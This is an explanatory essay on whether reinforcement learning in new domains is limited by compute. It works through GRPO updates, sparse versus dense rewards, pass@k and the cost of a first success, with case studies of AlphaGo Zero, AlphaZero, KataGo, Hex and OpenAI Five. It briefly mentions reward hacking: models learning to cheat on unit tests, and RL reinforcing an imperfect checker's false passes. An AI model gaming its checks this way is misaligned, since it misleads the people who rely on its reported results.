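# Is reinforcement learning in new domains limited by compute, or can it simply run longer?

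## The claim that reinforcement learning only needs more compute

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model by scoring the results of its actions and making higher-scoring behaviour more likely. DeepMind used it to build programs that play Go and chess better than any human. More recently, developers of large language models have used it to improve their models at mathematics and programming. Pretraining first teaches a language model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text, which produces a base model. RL then builds on what the base model can already do.

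Researchers disagree about whether compute, the amount of arithmetic a training run uses, limits RL in a new domain, meaning a kind of task on which the model has had no RL. Some hold that compute is not a fundamental barrier. They argue that if the score is sound, training can run longer, or start from random weights as it did in Go. Others agree that this is possible but say nobody could afford it, especially where pretraining gave the model nothing useful to start from.

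### What Douglas and Bricken argued

The clearest statement of the case for using more compute came in May 2025, in *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?*, podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's interview with Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Douglas worked on scaling up RL, and Bricken on interpretability, the study of how trained networks work internally. Patel raised the objection, based on a Tsinghua University study, that RL might only make a model quicker to produce answers that its base model could already reach with enough tries.

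Douglas doubted that the study had spent nearly as much compute on RL as had gone into pretraining the models it used, and he treats training compute as a decent proxy for how much new knowledge a model gains. He pointed to DeepMind's game-playing agents, which surpassed human level using only the RL signal. He said there is "nothing structurally limiting about the algorithm" that prevents RL from adding new knowledge to a network, given enough compute, the right algorithm and a clean reward. Bricken went further, saying that in principle RL could do all of the learning if some odd RL version of next-token prediction replaced the usual one.

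Douglas added important qualifications in the same conversation. He said that a model has to succeed sometimes in order to learn. One side always wins a two-player game, so there is always a reward, but most work that people want done doesn't guarantee one. Language models get around this because pretraining gives them a useful prior, so they do sensible things more often than chance. He contrasted their learning curves with those in RL papers from around 2017, which stay flat for a long time while the agent learns the basic mechanics of its world, then rise sharply. Language models mostly skip the flat part. Patel later asked why AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught player of board games, had not developed into a general AI. Douglas answered that it had no way to get its first rewards in the real world.

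Patel also asked whether every skill would need its own hand-built training environment, which could take a decade. Douglas treated this as a budgeting question, in which developers choose a point on a trade-off between two options. They can pay people to break a task into graded pieces, much as a university pays someone to mark homework question by question, or they can "just keep letting the monkey hit the typewriter" and rely on a good final reward. How far the second option gets depends on the strength of the prior. As a sign of where companies then stood on this trade-off, he noted that Nvidia, which sells the chips, had far more revenue than Scale AI, which sells human-made training data.

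With those qualifications, the claim is about how much compute it takes to replace a given amount of prior knowledge or paid help. Nobody in the interview estimated this, but a rough estimate requires only basic arithmetic and an account of what an RL update does.

### One update, step by step

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary (Bricken took 50,000 as a typical size), draws one, appends it to the text, and repeats. RL researchers call the model a policy, meaning a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action, here each token. An attempt is one complete try at a task, from the question to the final answer; papers usually call it a "rollout" or "episode". It may run to many thousands of tokens. When the attempt ends, a program checks the answer or runs the tests and returns a score, typically 1 for success and 0 for failure.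 A score that a program can compute is called a verifiable reward.

Dylan Patel and AJ (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, describe the method that the open-source community has mostly adopted, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model makes a group of attempts at the same question, anywhere from a few to hundreds. GRPO then gives each attempt an "advantage", for which *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) states the formula:

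A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

where r is the attempt's own reward. The update raises the probability of the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage and lowers it for tokens in attempts with a negative one.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts and one succeeds. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the successful attempt gets an advantage of about +2.65 and each failure gets about −0.38. The update therefore pushes the model strongly towards the success and weakly away from each failure. Every token in the successful attempt gets the same push, including any wrong turns that the model took and recovered from. It takes many attempts for the updates to reinforce the useful tokens more than the rest.

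RL is almost literally trial and error. *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (Salimans and Chen, 2018) describes the classical version, in which the agent takes random actions and becomes more likely to repeat them if they lead to a reward. The agent has no other way to discover good actions, so it can favour a good attempt over a bad one only after the good attempt has occurred.

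If all eight attempts fail, every reward is 0, the mean is 0, and every advantage is 0, so the question contributes nothing to the update. Scoring failures at −1 wouldn't help, because the mean would also be −1 and the advantages would still be 0. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) calls the set of problems on which this keeps happening the dead zone. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists GRPO and three other methods under which a question with no correct attempt yields no gradient. Some methods use a second network to predict the expected reward. Until that network learns to expect failure, a failed attempt can still push the policy away from the wrong answer it just gave, but not towards the right one.

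Groups in which every attempt fails are common. *Don't Waste Mistakes* (2025) reports a training run with 16 attempts per question in which nearly 45% of groups failed entirely early on, and about 35% still did at the end. The compute used for those attempts produced no training signal. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) attributes part of this to poor allocation, since giving every question eight attempts is more than easy questions need and too few for hard ones. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, a group of G attempts fails entirely with probability (1 − p)^G. At p = 1% and G = 8, this probability is 92%.

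The model may still learn to solve a question it fails now. The same run trains on thousands of other questions, and what the model learns from them can raise p on the hard one, so that a later group contains a success. Much of the hope for running RL longer depends on this spillover, and no formula predicts its size.

Pretraining doesn't have this problem, because the text supplies the right answer at every position. If the model gave the correct next token a probability of 1%, the update raises that probability, and this happens for every token. For this reason, Bricken described pretraining as RL with a very dense reward. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, Toby Ord estimates that the model gains up to 16 bits of information per token early in pretraining and about 3 bits per token for most of it. At 3 bits per token, ten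 thousand tokens of text carry about 30,000 bits. A pass-or-fail score on an RL attempt of the same length carries at most one bit, and averages about 0.0015 bits if one attempt in 10,000 succeeds.

RL works on language models even though it provides far fewer bits of information than pretraining. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) notes that strong gains can appear within as few as ten RL steps, which is basically impossible in pretraining. The essay's explanation, which it labels as speculative, is that pretraining's many bits mostly concern things other than the task, while RL's single bit concerns exactly whether the attempt succeeded. This answers the objection that RL provides too little information, but only for models that start close to the goal. The essay accepts that RL can cover a short distance from the base model very efficiently but can't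 supply the vast number of bits needed to learn, say, language from scratch.

### Rewards along the way, and counting more than one try

A sparse reward scores only final success, while a dense reward also scores steps along the way. If eight attempts all fail, a sparse reward gives them the same score, so their advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from them. A dense reward usually gives them different scores, so the update shifts the model towards the least bad attempt.

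In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) trained models on a deliberately simple task, producing one exact film quotation. With a sparse reward, a model that started at a success rate of about 3.5% plateaued for 40 steps and then learned the task. A smaller model that started at about 0.5% never learned it. They then tried a dense reward based on edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the output into the target. They conclude that a dense and correct reward can teach a model behaviour that its base version almost never produces.

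The gap between 3.5% and 0.5% does not establish a general law. At 0.5% we expect one success every 200 attempts, so a bigger group or a longer run should have found some, and the two models also differed in size. The dense reward also required having the target, because it was computed as an edit distance to it. Clay and colleagues ran a second test on a single competition math problem, for which they built a grader that gave partial credit for five components of the known solution. A dense reward relies on knowledge of how to do the task, which somebody has to supply in a new domain.

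Developers pay for expert help in writing questions and grading answers. According to Patel and AJ, laboratories were recruiting people with doctorates in science and engineering to write hard questions and the rubrics another model uses to grade the answers. OpenAI gathered more than 260 physicians to write rubrics for a set of health questions. Alibaba's Qwen-3 is often cited for using little data, with fewer than 4,000 question-and-answer pairs in one stage of RL, but even those had to be heavily filtered to find the hardest questions the model could still solve.

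One more measure comes up throughout this debate. The success rate p is the probability that a single attempt succeeds. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts does. For one question with independent attempts,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and a benchmark's pass@k is the average over its questions. At p = 1%, pass@1 is 1% and pass@256 is about 92%. At p = 1 in 10,000, pass@256 is still only 2.5%. Pass@k matters here because RL trains on groups of attempts: a question with a poor pass@1 and a decent pass@16 gives a group of 16 something to work with. It also shows how slippery it is to say that a base model "can" solve a problem. Any answer with a probability above zero appears eventually if k is large enough.

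### The price of a first success

If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the first success takes 1/p attempts on average, but it can take much longer. The chance of no success in the first 1/p attempts is about 37%, and a 95% chance of at least one success takes about 3/p attempts.

By the usual rule of thumb, a model needs 2 FLOP (arithmetic operations) per parameter to generate a token. If it uses 100 billion parameters for each token and an attempt is 10,000 tokens long, each attempt takes 2 × 10^15 FLOP. One success then takes about 2 × 10^19 FLOP at p = 1 in 10,000, and about 2 × 10^24 at p = 1 in a billion.

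Those numbers can be compared with the compute used to pretrain GPT-4. Ord's rough figures for the model, in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative piece, are 10^12 parameters and 10^13 tokens of training text. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token (training on a token takes about three times as much compute as generating one), pretraining would have taken about 6 × 10^25 FLOP if every parameter was used for every token. At a success rate of one in 10,000, getting one correct answer to one question takes only about a three-millionth of that compute. At one in a billion, it takes about a thirtieth.

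The chance of completing a long task can fall to one in a billion sooner than one might think. Suppose a task needs 20 correct steps, and the model finds each one with probability 0.5, independently of the others. It then completes the task with probability 0.5^20, or about once in a million attempts, which is feasible for a task somebody cares about. If the chance per step is 0.1 instead, the model succeeds once in 10^20 attempts, so a fivefold drop at each step makes success on the whole task about 10^14 times less likely.

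If each step earns a reward and the model can build on it, the attempts needed for each step add up instead of multiplying. When the model has a 0.1 chance of finding a step, it needs ten attempts on average. Once it has learned that step, it repeats it and searches for the next, so 20 steps take about 200 attempts.

| Case | Expected attempts | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate 1 in 10,000 | 10^4 | 2 × 10^19 |
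| 20 steps at 0.5, reward only at the end | about 10^6 | 2 × 10^21 |
| Success rate 1 in a billion | 10^9 | 2 × 10^24 |
| 20 steps at 0.1, reward only at the end | 10^20 | 2 × 10^35 |
| 20 steps at 0.1, each step rewarded and kept | about 200 | 4 × 10^17 |

The same collapse from multiplying to adding shows up in real training. Salimans and Chen worked on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player must get down a ladder, down a rope, down another ladder, over a skull and up a third ladder before touching the first key. The chance of getting the key is the product of the chances of those five moves, and random play earns a reward about once in half a million steps. Salimans and Chen recorded one demonstration and started the agent right next to the key. When it could reach the key reliably from there, they moved the starting point slightly back, and so on to the start of the game.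 On a toy problem this cut the training time from exponential in the number of steps to quadratic. (The number of attempts grows in proportion to the number of steps, and each attempt gets longer too, hence the square.)

The agent scored 74,500 points in the game, compared with 71,500 in the demonstration. The human demonstration and a simulator that can restart from any moment replaced a vast number of random attempts. Training still took 128 graphics processors two weeks and about 50 billion frames of play, a substantial amount of compute by the standards of 2018. The method also worked much less well on two other Atari games, Gravitar and Pitfall.

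The arithmetic makes several simplifying assumptions. It holds p fixed until the first success, although learning from other questions can raise p with no extra compute. It stops at one success, when learning a task takes many, although each success the model learns from reduces the compute needed for the next. It leaves out the compute used by the update and the time hardware sits idle while a slow environment responds. It also assumes a perfect checker, which gets harder to defend as p falls. If a checker wrongly passes one bad answer in a million and the true success rate is one in a billion, RL will reinforce about a thousand false successes for every real one. Douglas himself mentioned models that learned to cheat on unit tests. A reward that is accurate enough at p = 10% may be useless at p = 10^-9, and extra compute only turns up more of its errors.

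The weakest assumption is that the steps are independent, and it can fail in either direction. In *h1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) chained school-level word problems so that each answer fed into the next question. Their model solved single problems 82.8% of the time. If the steps were independent, it would have solved 68.5% of two-problem chains, but it solved only 35.1%. Keeping track of intermediate results is evidently a separate skill, and multiplying single-step success rates makes long tasks look easier than they are.

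The opposite happens when the steps share a cause. Suppose a model picks the right overall approach in one attempt out of ten, and whenever it does, it gets all 20 steps right. Each step then has a success rate of 0.1, as in the table, but the whole task also succeeds one time in ten, instead of the table's one in 10^20. Good pretraining plausibly has much of this effect, because it teaches approaches that bring whole runs of correct steps with them. For Douglas's argument to work, this has to be a large part of what he means by "prior".

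Motwani and colleagues also trained a model to solve chains of problems by scoring only the final answer, so nobody had to grade the intermediate steps. They started with single problems and lengthened the chains one problem at a time, up to five. Accuracy on chains of five rose from 3.6% to 9.8%, while training on chains of five from the start brought no improvement. They prove, under their own assumptions, that such a curriculum reduces the number of samples needed from exponential to polynomial in the length of the chain. The method requires easier versions that lead up to the hard task, which are simple to arrange in mathematics.

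Could a cleverer algorithm avoid the 1/p altogether? Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, give a partial answer in theory. They define a coverage coefficient: the largest ratio between the probability that the best policy gives an answer and the probability that the base model gives it. If the best policy always produces one particular answer and the base model produces it with probability p, the coefficient is 1/p. They then show that any algorithm which reaches the model only by drawing samples from it must, in the worst case, draw at least about that many. (If training heavily penalises drifting away from the base model, the bound is lower, because the target itself then sits closer to home.)

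Clever exploration can greatly reduce the number of answers that need scoring, but the model still has to sample many answers. The proof covers a simplified class of policies, so it is only a guide to how real language models behave. Foster and colleagues also find a way around this requirement, which matches the 20-step example. Under further assumptions, if an algorithm explores piece by piece, the amount of sampling it needs depends on how well the base model covers each piece rather than the whole answer.

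### What "limited by compute" can mean

People on both sides use this phrase for situations that call for different responses.

The strongest reading is that RL cannot learn the task with any amount of compute. That requires a success rate of exactly zero, and *Max Out GRPO Signal* notes that no amount of sampling extracts a signal at that rate. An agent that lacks an action the task requires has a success rate of zero, but language models rarely do, because they give every token some probability. Douglas is mathematically right to reject this reading, but that does little for his argument. A policy that picks at random from 50,000 tokens produces one particular 100-token answer about once in 10^470 attempts, which is finite but far too many to run in practice.

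A second kind of limit is a ceiling, the performance that a training curve approaches as compute grows while the recipe (the model, data and method) stays fixed. In this case RL works and successes are plentiful, but further training yields smaller and smaller gains. More compute will not raise the ceiling, though a change of recipe may. In the experiments of Motwani and colleagues, training on a fixed mix of problems soon stopped improving the model, while the staged curriculum kept improving it for up to five times as many steps. Douglas's formula requires "the right algorithm" as well as enough compute, so a ceiling under one recipe doesn't refute him. But that requirement makes his claim hard to test, since any plateau can count as evidence of the wrong algorithm.

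In other cases, the success rate is above zero and performance would eventually improve, but training would cost more than anyone would pay. Most of the serious disagreement is about these cases. It has no general answer, because whether training is worth the cost depends on the success rate p, the length of an attempt, whether individual steps can be rewarded, and the value of the finished skill.

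A flat training curve may mean that the model never succeeds, that it succeeds too rarely for successes to show up in the sampled groups, or that it has reached its ceiling. Counting successes helps to tell these cases apart. A run at its ceiling has many successes, but if a run has none, its success probability p may be zero or just small. Only more sampling or an easier version of the task can show which.

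Running longer and starting from scratch also differ more than the usual phrasing suggests. Running longer keeps the base model and adds more attempts, which is reasonable when some attempts already succeed or when progress on neighbouring tasks keeps raising p, the probability of success. Starting from scratch means training from random weights, with no pretraining and no human examples. This can be the better choice because pretraining can mislead as well as help, and it may have made the winning behaviour less likely than it would be under random weights.

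But starting from scratch gives up the pretraining that makes p high enough to learn from on most tasks that involve language. It suits settings where random behaviour earns a reward fairly often, such as a game between two beginners that one of them has to win. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* makes the same distinction. RL from scratch had to supply all the knowledge itself, and it took millions of hours of play to learn simple Atari games that a person picks up in minutes. The person, like the pretrained model, starts with knowledge of how to see and act. The fact that Go was learned from scratch is therefore little reassurance when a language model has stalled on a new task, unless an untrained player would also earn rewards on that task.

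## Go and Dota 2: learning from random play

An untrained program playing Go against itself earns rewards from its first game. So does one playing Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five fight over a map for about 45 minutes. In both games, developers trained a program from random weights until it beat the best human players. These are the strongest cases for the claim that RL only needs more compute, and the developers published enough detail to show what the compute achieved.

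### How AlphaGo Zero learned

DeepMind's AlphaGo Lee first learned to predict the moves of human experts, then improved through RL. In March 2016, it beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017) introduced AlphaGo Zero, which started with the rules but no human games.

AlphaGo Zero combines one neural network with a search. The network takes a board position and outputs a probability for each possible move and a value that estimates who will win. The weights start out random, so both outputs are noise at first. The program plays against itself, and before each move it runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which explores 1,600 continuations from the current position. The search favours moves that have led to good values, and moves to which the network gives a high probability but which the search has rarely tried. The program chooses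 its move according to how often the search visited each one. At the end of the game, the rules determine the winner.

Training then adjusts the network to reduce this loss:

l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

Here z is the result of the game (+1 or −1), v is the value the network predicted, π is the search's distribution over moves, and p is the network's distribution over moves. The first term makes the network better at judging positions, the second pulls its move probabilities towards those of the search, and the last keeps its weights θ small. A better network makes the next search stronger, and the loop repeats.

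The second term differs greatly from GRPO, which reinforces or discourages every token in an attempt equally. AlphaGo Zero gives each position in a game its own target, a full set of move probabilities. These targets come from search rather than from humans, and they are useful because looking ahead usually finds better moves than the network's first guess. GRPO has no search step, so success in Go is evidence for RL combined with search and applies only loosely to language models trained on final scores.

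AlphaGo Zero's first run lasted about three days and 4.9 million games. It overtook AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours, although AlphaGo Lee had trained for several months. After 72 hours it beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0. In that match it used one machine with four TPUs (Google's chips for neural networks), while AlphaGo Lee used 48.

Each move took about 0.4 seconds of search and a Go game lasts roughly 150 moves, so one machine would need about nine years to play 4.9 million games. Playing them in three days must have taken more than a thousand machines of that speed running at once.

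Silver and colleagues then ran a larger version for 40 days and 29 million games, with a network twice as deep. It reached an Elo rating of 5,185, compared with 3,739 for AlphaGo Lee (a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games). It's hard to say how much of this difference came from the longer run and how much from the bigger network. The network scored only 3,055 without search, so over 2,000 points depended on looking ahead during play as well as in training.

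### What the human games were worth

To measure the value of human data, Silver and colleagues trained a second network of the same design to predict moves in human games. This network played better at first and remained better at predicting expert moves, but the self-taught program overtook it in playing strength within 24 hours of training on DeepMind's hardware.

That result is limited because the second network only imitated people and was not trained with RL afterwards. AlphaGo Master, which used AlphaGo Zero's algorithm and architecture but added human games and hand-designed features, is a closer comparison. AlphaGo Master had beaten the strongest professionals 60–0 online. The version of AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days beat it 89–11.

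Human examples may have limited AlphaGo Master. AlphaGo Zero found many standard human corner sequences by itself and later chose previously unknown variations over them. It learned ladders, long capturing sequences that human beginners learn early, only late in training. The match between the two programs shows that a Go program trained without human games can beat one trained with them. It doesn't isolate the effect of those games, though, because AlphaGo Master also used different features.

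### AlphaZero and the chips behind a few hours

In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) removed most of what was specific to Go and applied the resulting algorithm, AlphaZero, to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. They trained a separate network from random weights for each game, with almost the same settings.

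| Game | Self-play games | Training time | Result of a 100-game match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 44 million | 9 hours | No losses to Stockfish, the 2016 computer champion |
| Shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | 8 losses to Elmo, the 2017 computer champion |
| Go | 21 million | 34 hours | 60–40 against the three-day AlphaGo Zero |

AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours, but it used 5,000 TPUs to generate games and another 64 to train the network. Generating those games on a single TPU would have taken more than two years.

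Estimates of the compute used for the Go run differ. The 34 hours above is consistent with the preprint's other figures. At 0.2 seconds a move, 21 million games of 150 moves would occupy 5,000 chips for about 35 hours, or roughly 20 TPU-years. DeepMind's later announcement, *AlphaZero shedding new light on chess shogi and Go*, gives 13 days for Go, presumably for a different run, which would be nearly 180 TPU-years if all 5,000 chips ran throughout. A third estimate, from the developer of a rival program described below, is 41 TPU-years. By any of these estimates, only a few organisations could have afforded the run in 2017.

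### Why an untrained player can learn Go

Self-play solves the problem of the first reward. A random player facing a champion would almost never win, so by the 1/p arithmetic it could wait practically forever for a success. Against a copy of itself it wins about half the time. As it improves, so does its opponent, and its success rate stays near one half. The program always has an opponent of suitable strength, without anyone having to design a sequence of harder tasks. (Chess is slightly less convenient, because games can end in draws.)

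Go also has a perfect simulator. AlphaZero used the rules to work out which position follows each move, to recognise the end of a game and to score it. The score is always right, so a longer run doesn't expose errors in the scoring. A computer can also play millions of games without waiting for anything outside itself.

Go also suits the type of network used. Silver and colleagues point out that its rules are the same everywhere on the board, depend on neighbouring points and don't change when the board is rotated. Convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across a grid, have the first two properties built in. Chess fits less well, since a queen can cross the board in one move and pawns only move forward. AlphaZero still mastered chess, so the fit between game and network explains little of its success. In chess, it still had the exact rules and an opponent at the right level.

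### KataGo: the same strength for a fiftieth of the compute

The cost of learning Go fell quickly after AlphaZero. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, introduced KataGo, which also began with random play and used no human games. It trained for 19 days on about 27 V100 graphics processors, or 1.4 GPU-years. That made it stronger than ELF OpenGo, Facebook's replication of AlphaZero, which had used about 74 GPU-years on the same type of chip. Wu gives the saving as a factor of 50. The factor doesn't apply directly to AlphaZero itself, which ran on TPUs. (Wu is also the source of the 41 TPU-year estimate for AlphaZero.)

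Much of the saving came from learning more from each game. A Go game produces only one result, so a program that searches deeply before every move uses a lot of compute for each result. KataGo searched deeply on only a quarter of its turns and moved quickly on the rest, which let it finish more games. It trained its move probabilities only on the turns with a deep search.

KataGo also learned to predict the final score and which player would end up owning each point on the board. If the program loses because it misjudged one corner, the ownership prediction identifies that corner, which the result alone can't do. This is close to the dense reward discussed earlier. Someone who knew Go had to think of it, but labeling takes no extra work because the finished board already contains the labels.

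Wu removed the main techniques one at a time in shorter runs and measured how much longer training took without each. The factors ranged from 1.25 to 1.65 and multiply to about 9.1. General techniques account for a factor of about 3.6 and those specific to Go for about 2.6. Wu thinks 9.1 underestimates their combined effect, because several techniques were still becoming more useful when the two-day runs ended. He attributes some of the remaining gap to infrastructure and implementation.

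Estimates of the compute a domain needs therefore depend heavily on the method, and can be out of date within two years. This supports the optimists, but part of KataGo's reduction in compute came from human knowledge of Go, and the same reduction can't be assumed for other games. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) names KataGo as its closest practical precedent, but notes that the best way to divide compute in Go, where games are long, need not be the best in chess.

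KataGo kept getting stronger with more training. Its later networks had trained for over 15,000 GPU-days, about 30 times the original 513, according to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). The paper also reports that opponents trained specifically to exploit KataGo beat it. Self-play prepares a program for positions that arise in its own games, but an opponent with a strange enough style can lead it into other positions. More self-play may never reach those, even when the program's rating keeps rising.

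### What ten times the compute buys in Hex

Go takes too much compute for a careful study of how playing strength depends on compute. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) used Hex instead, in which two players take turns placing tokens and try to connect their own two sides of the board. The rules are the same at any board size, so Jones could make the problem harder in small steps. He trained about 200 AlphaZero-style agents on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, varying the network size and the length of training. An existing program, MoHex, plays perfectly at these sizes, so he could measure every agent against the same standard.

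Each agent improved along an S-shaped curve and then levelled off. Jones defined the compute frontier as the best result any agent achieved at each amount of compute. The frontier kept rising after individual runs had flattened, because larger networks overtook smaller ones. In Hex, training a given network for longer helps only up to a point, after which further improvement requires a larger network.

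On the rising part of the frontier, ten times more compute added about 500 Elo points. An agent with twice its opponent's compute won about two games in three. There were no sudden jumps that might have marked the discovery of a key idea, and results on small boards predicted results on larger boards well. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that Neumann and Gros found similar scaling with compute in two other games, Connect Four and Pentago. In games like these, a developer can estimate how much compute a given strength requires before training an agent to reach it.

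In the same study, each increase of one in board width multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven. It also multiplied the compute needed to improve on random play at all, by a factor of four according to Jones, though the parameters of his own fit suggest closer to two. So even in a game that always has a winner, the initial period of training in which play is no better than random gets longer as the board gets bigger.

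Reaching perfect play on the 9×9 board took a little under three hours on one consumer graphics card. If the sevenfold increase continued to 19×19, the size of a Go board, perfect play would take about 280 million times as much compute, or nearly 100,000 years on that card. This extrapolates far beyond the sizes Jones tested, and perfect play is a much higher standard than beating people. But it shows how a task can be learnable, with smooth improvement, and still need too much compute at a larger size. The optimists are right about Hex at every size in principle, but in practice only up to the largest board the budget covers.

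### Dota 2: a much harder game

Go programs see the whole board and choose from a few hundred moves. Dota 2 is more like messy real tasks. Each team sees only the area near its own units and buildings, and players have to fight, gather gold and coordinate with teammates. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI's program, OpenAI Five, which made about 20,000 decisions per game. For each decision, it chose among 8,000 to 80,000 possible actions, depending on the character it controlled.

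OpenAI Five learned Dota 2 by self-play from random weights, without a tree search. It used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which makes an action more likely when it turns out better than a second output of the network predicted. It played 80% of its games against its current version and 20% against older ones. The older opponents were meant to stop it from forgetting how to deal with strategies that its latest version no longer used.

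In April 2019, OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0. OpenAI then let the public play against it, and it won 99.4% of 7,257 games (counting as wins the games that humans abandoned). The games used a somewhat reduced version of Dota 2, in which teams chose from 17 of the 117 heroes (playable characters) and OpenAI removed a few items that let one player control several units. Hand-written scripts made some of OpenAI Five's decisions, including which items to buy.

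The run had started on 30 June 2018. That August, OpenAI Five lost both its games against professionals at The International, Dota 2's main championship. Eight months later, it beat the best professionals. Over the same period, OpenAI also more than tripled the network's parameter count and gave the program more information about the game, so longer training was only part of what changed, as with the 40-day AlphaGo Zero.

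### A reward for more than winning

A win after 20,000 decisions gives little indication of which decisions helped, so Berner and colleagues used a shaped reward, which adds points for intermediate results that players generally regard as good. Each hero on a team got 5 points if the team won and 6 for each enemy barracks it destroyed. A hero lost 1 point for dying and got 0.006 points for each unit of gold, so before any adjustment, 1,000 gold brought a hero more points than winning the game.

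Several adjustments kept these points in proportion. The program subtracted the enemy team's average reward from each hero's, so that one side could gain only at the other's expense. It also scaled down every reward except the one for winning as the game went on, because heroes grow much more powerful and late play would otherwise dominate the total. Finally, it shared rewards within the team:

hero's reward = (1 − τ) × own reward + τ × team average

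OpenAI called τ "team spirit". A low value helped at first, when heroes had to learn to move and fight individually. OpenAI later raised it to 1 so that the heroes would play for each other.

People who knew the game designed this reward at the start of the project and made only minor changes later. This was a small amount of human knowledge for a system of this size, but it greatly reduced the play needed. In a small-scale test, Berner and colleagues based the reward only on whether the program won or lost. The program learned much more slowly but still reached 155 on their skill scale. On that scale, random play scores 0, a simple scripted program scores about 100, and a player rated 8.3 points higher than its opponent wins about 80% of games.

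This is some of the best evidence for Douglas's position, because a program with no pretraining learned from one final result per game. Self-play made that possible by ensuring that one side won. The creeps, computer-controlled units that constantly march on the enemy base, probably also helped by bringing games to an end even when the players were very bad. But the version that beat OG scored 254, and nobody continued the win-only run to find out whether it would reach that score or how much compute that would take.

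Even with the shaped reward, the agents failed to learn parts of the game, such as killing Roshan, a powerful creature that gives teams a valuable prize when it dies. Early versions always lost to Roshan, and by the time later versions were strong enough to win, they had learned to stay away. The developers therefore randomized Roshan's health in each training game, sometimes setting it near zero, so that weak teams could occasionally kill it and learn that it was worth attacking. Although every self-play game has a winner, agents may never get the first success they need to learn a particular skill.

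The shaped reward also probably caused training to miss an improvement. While debugging, a team member found that setting 128 of the network's parameters to zero raised its win rate to about 55% against the unchanged version, while the shaped reward stayed about the same.

### Surgery, and the run that started again

OpenAI's engineers kept changing the program as they built it, adding actions and information, enlarging the network, and adapting to Valve's new versions of Dota 2. Such changes normally require retraining from scratch because the old weights no longer fit. Changes came about every two weeks, and the current version had taken months to train, so starting over each time was impractical.

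The engineers developed a set of techniques they called surgery, which converts an old network into one that fits the new design and plays as well as before. To add units to a layer, for example, they gave the new units random incoming weights and set all their outgoing weights to zero. The new units had no effect at first, so the program played exactly as before, and further training could gradually put them to use. Random outgoing weights would have spread noise through the network and destroyed what it had learned.

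Some changes didn't allow an exact conversion, and many attempts failed, but over twenty succeeded in ten months. One of the later updates came eight days before the match against OG, far too late to train a new program.

To check how much time surgery had saved, Berner and colleagues trained a second program, Rerun, from random weights between May and July 2019. It used the final version of the game, network and code from the beginning.

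| Approach | Time | Compute for updates, in petaflop/s-days | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run, continued by surgery | 10 months | 770 ± 50 | Beat the world champions |
| Rerun, from scratch in the final setting | 2 months | 150 ± 5 | Won over 98% of games against the final OpenAI Five |
| A restart after each of 20 major changes | 40 months (estimate) | about 3,000 (20 × Rerun) | Nobody tried it |

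Rerun became stronger than the continued run with about a fifth of the compute, and it was still improving when OpenAI stopped it. The continued run had levelled off at a lower skill level. Its earlier training had helped the project progress, but apparently also left it less able to improve than a fresh network. This is a good argument for starting again when the task is fixed and the training method works.

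A new domain rarely offers either one. The settings that let Rerun use less compute came from the ten-month run, and Berner and colleagues say that Rerun would have been impossible without the lessons of that run. The 150 petaflop/s-days are therefore the compute needed to repeat a success. The first success took at least 770, not counting failed experiments. The 40-month figure is also only a rough upper estimate, since a team that had to restart training after each change would have made fewer changes.

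Starting again also caused a problem. One powerful item, the Divine Rapier, drops to the ground when its owner dies, and enemies can pick it up. The item was available to the new program from the start, and the program got worse when it began to use it. When the developers repeated the experiment with the item banned, the program kept improving. The original program first encountered the Rapier only after its heroes were already sharing all their rewards, which may be why it didn't have this problem.

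None of this took much compute by today's standards. A petaflop/s-day is 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP, so the main run used about 6.7 × 10^22 FLOP for its updates. Pretraining GPT-4 probably took hundreds of times as much. Updates made up only about 30% of the run's cost. Another 30% went on running the network to choose actions during play, and 30% on the processors that ran the game. Even if the whole run cost more than three times as much as the updates, a leading developer could now easily afford it. The claim that RL from scratch costs too much is therefore weak for domains like this one.

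### Why AlphaZero did not become a general system

The programs could learn slowly because they could generate more experience so easily. OpenAI Five trained on a batch of about two million frames every two seconds, and it needed fresh data. In smaller runs tested by Berner and colleagues, using the same data two or three times could halve the speed of learning, and using it eight times could prevent the program from becoming competent at all. Adding machines also brought diminishing returns. Early in training, a program using batches eight times larger reached a given skill level only about 2.5 times sooner.

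The method's need for new experience limits where it can be used. Berner and colleagues hypothesise that it would work in other continuous games between two opposing teams, provided that developers can run hundreds of thousands of copies of the game at once. That covers many games but excludes most work that people are paid to do. A program can't, for example, negotiate a contract against itself a million times and get a correct score each time.

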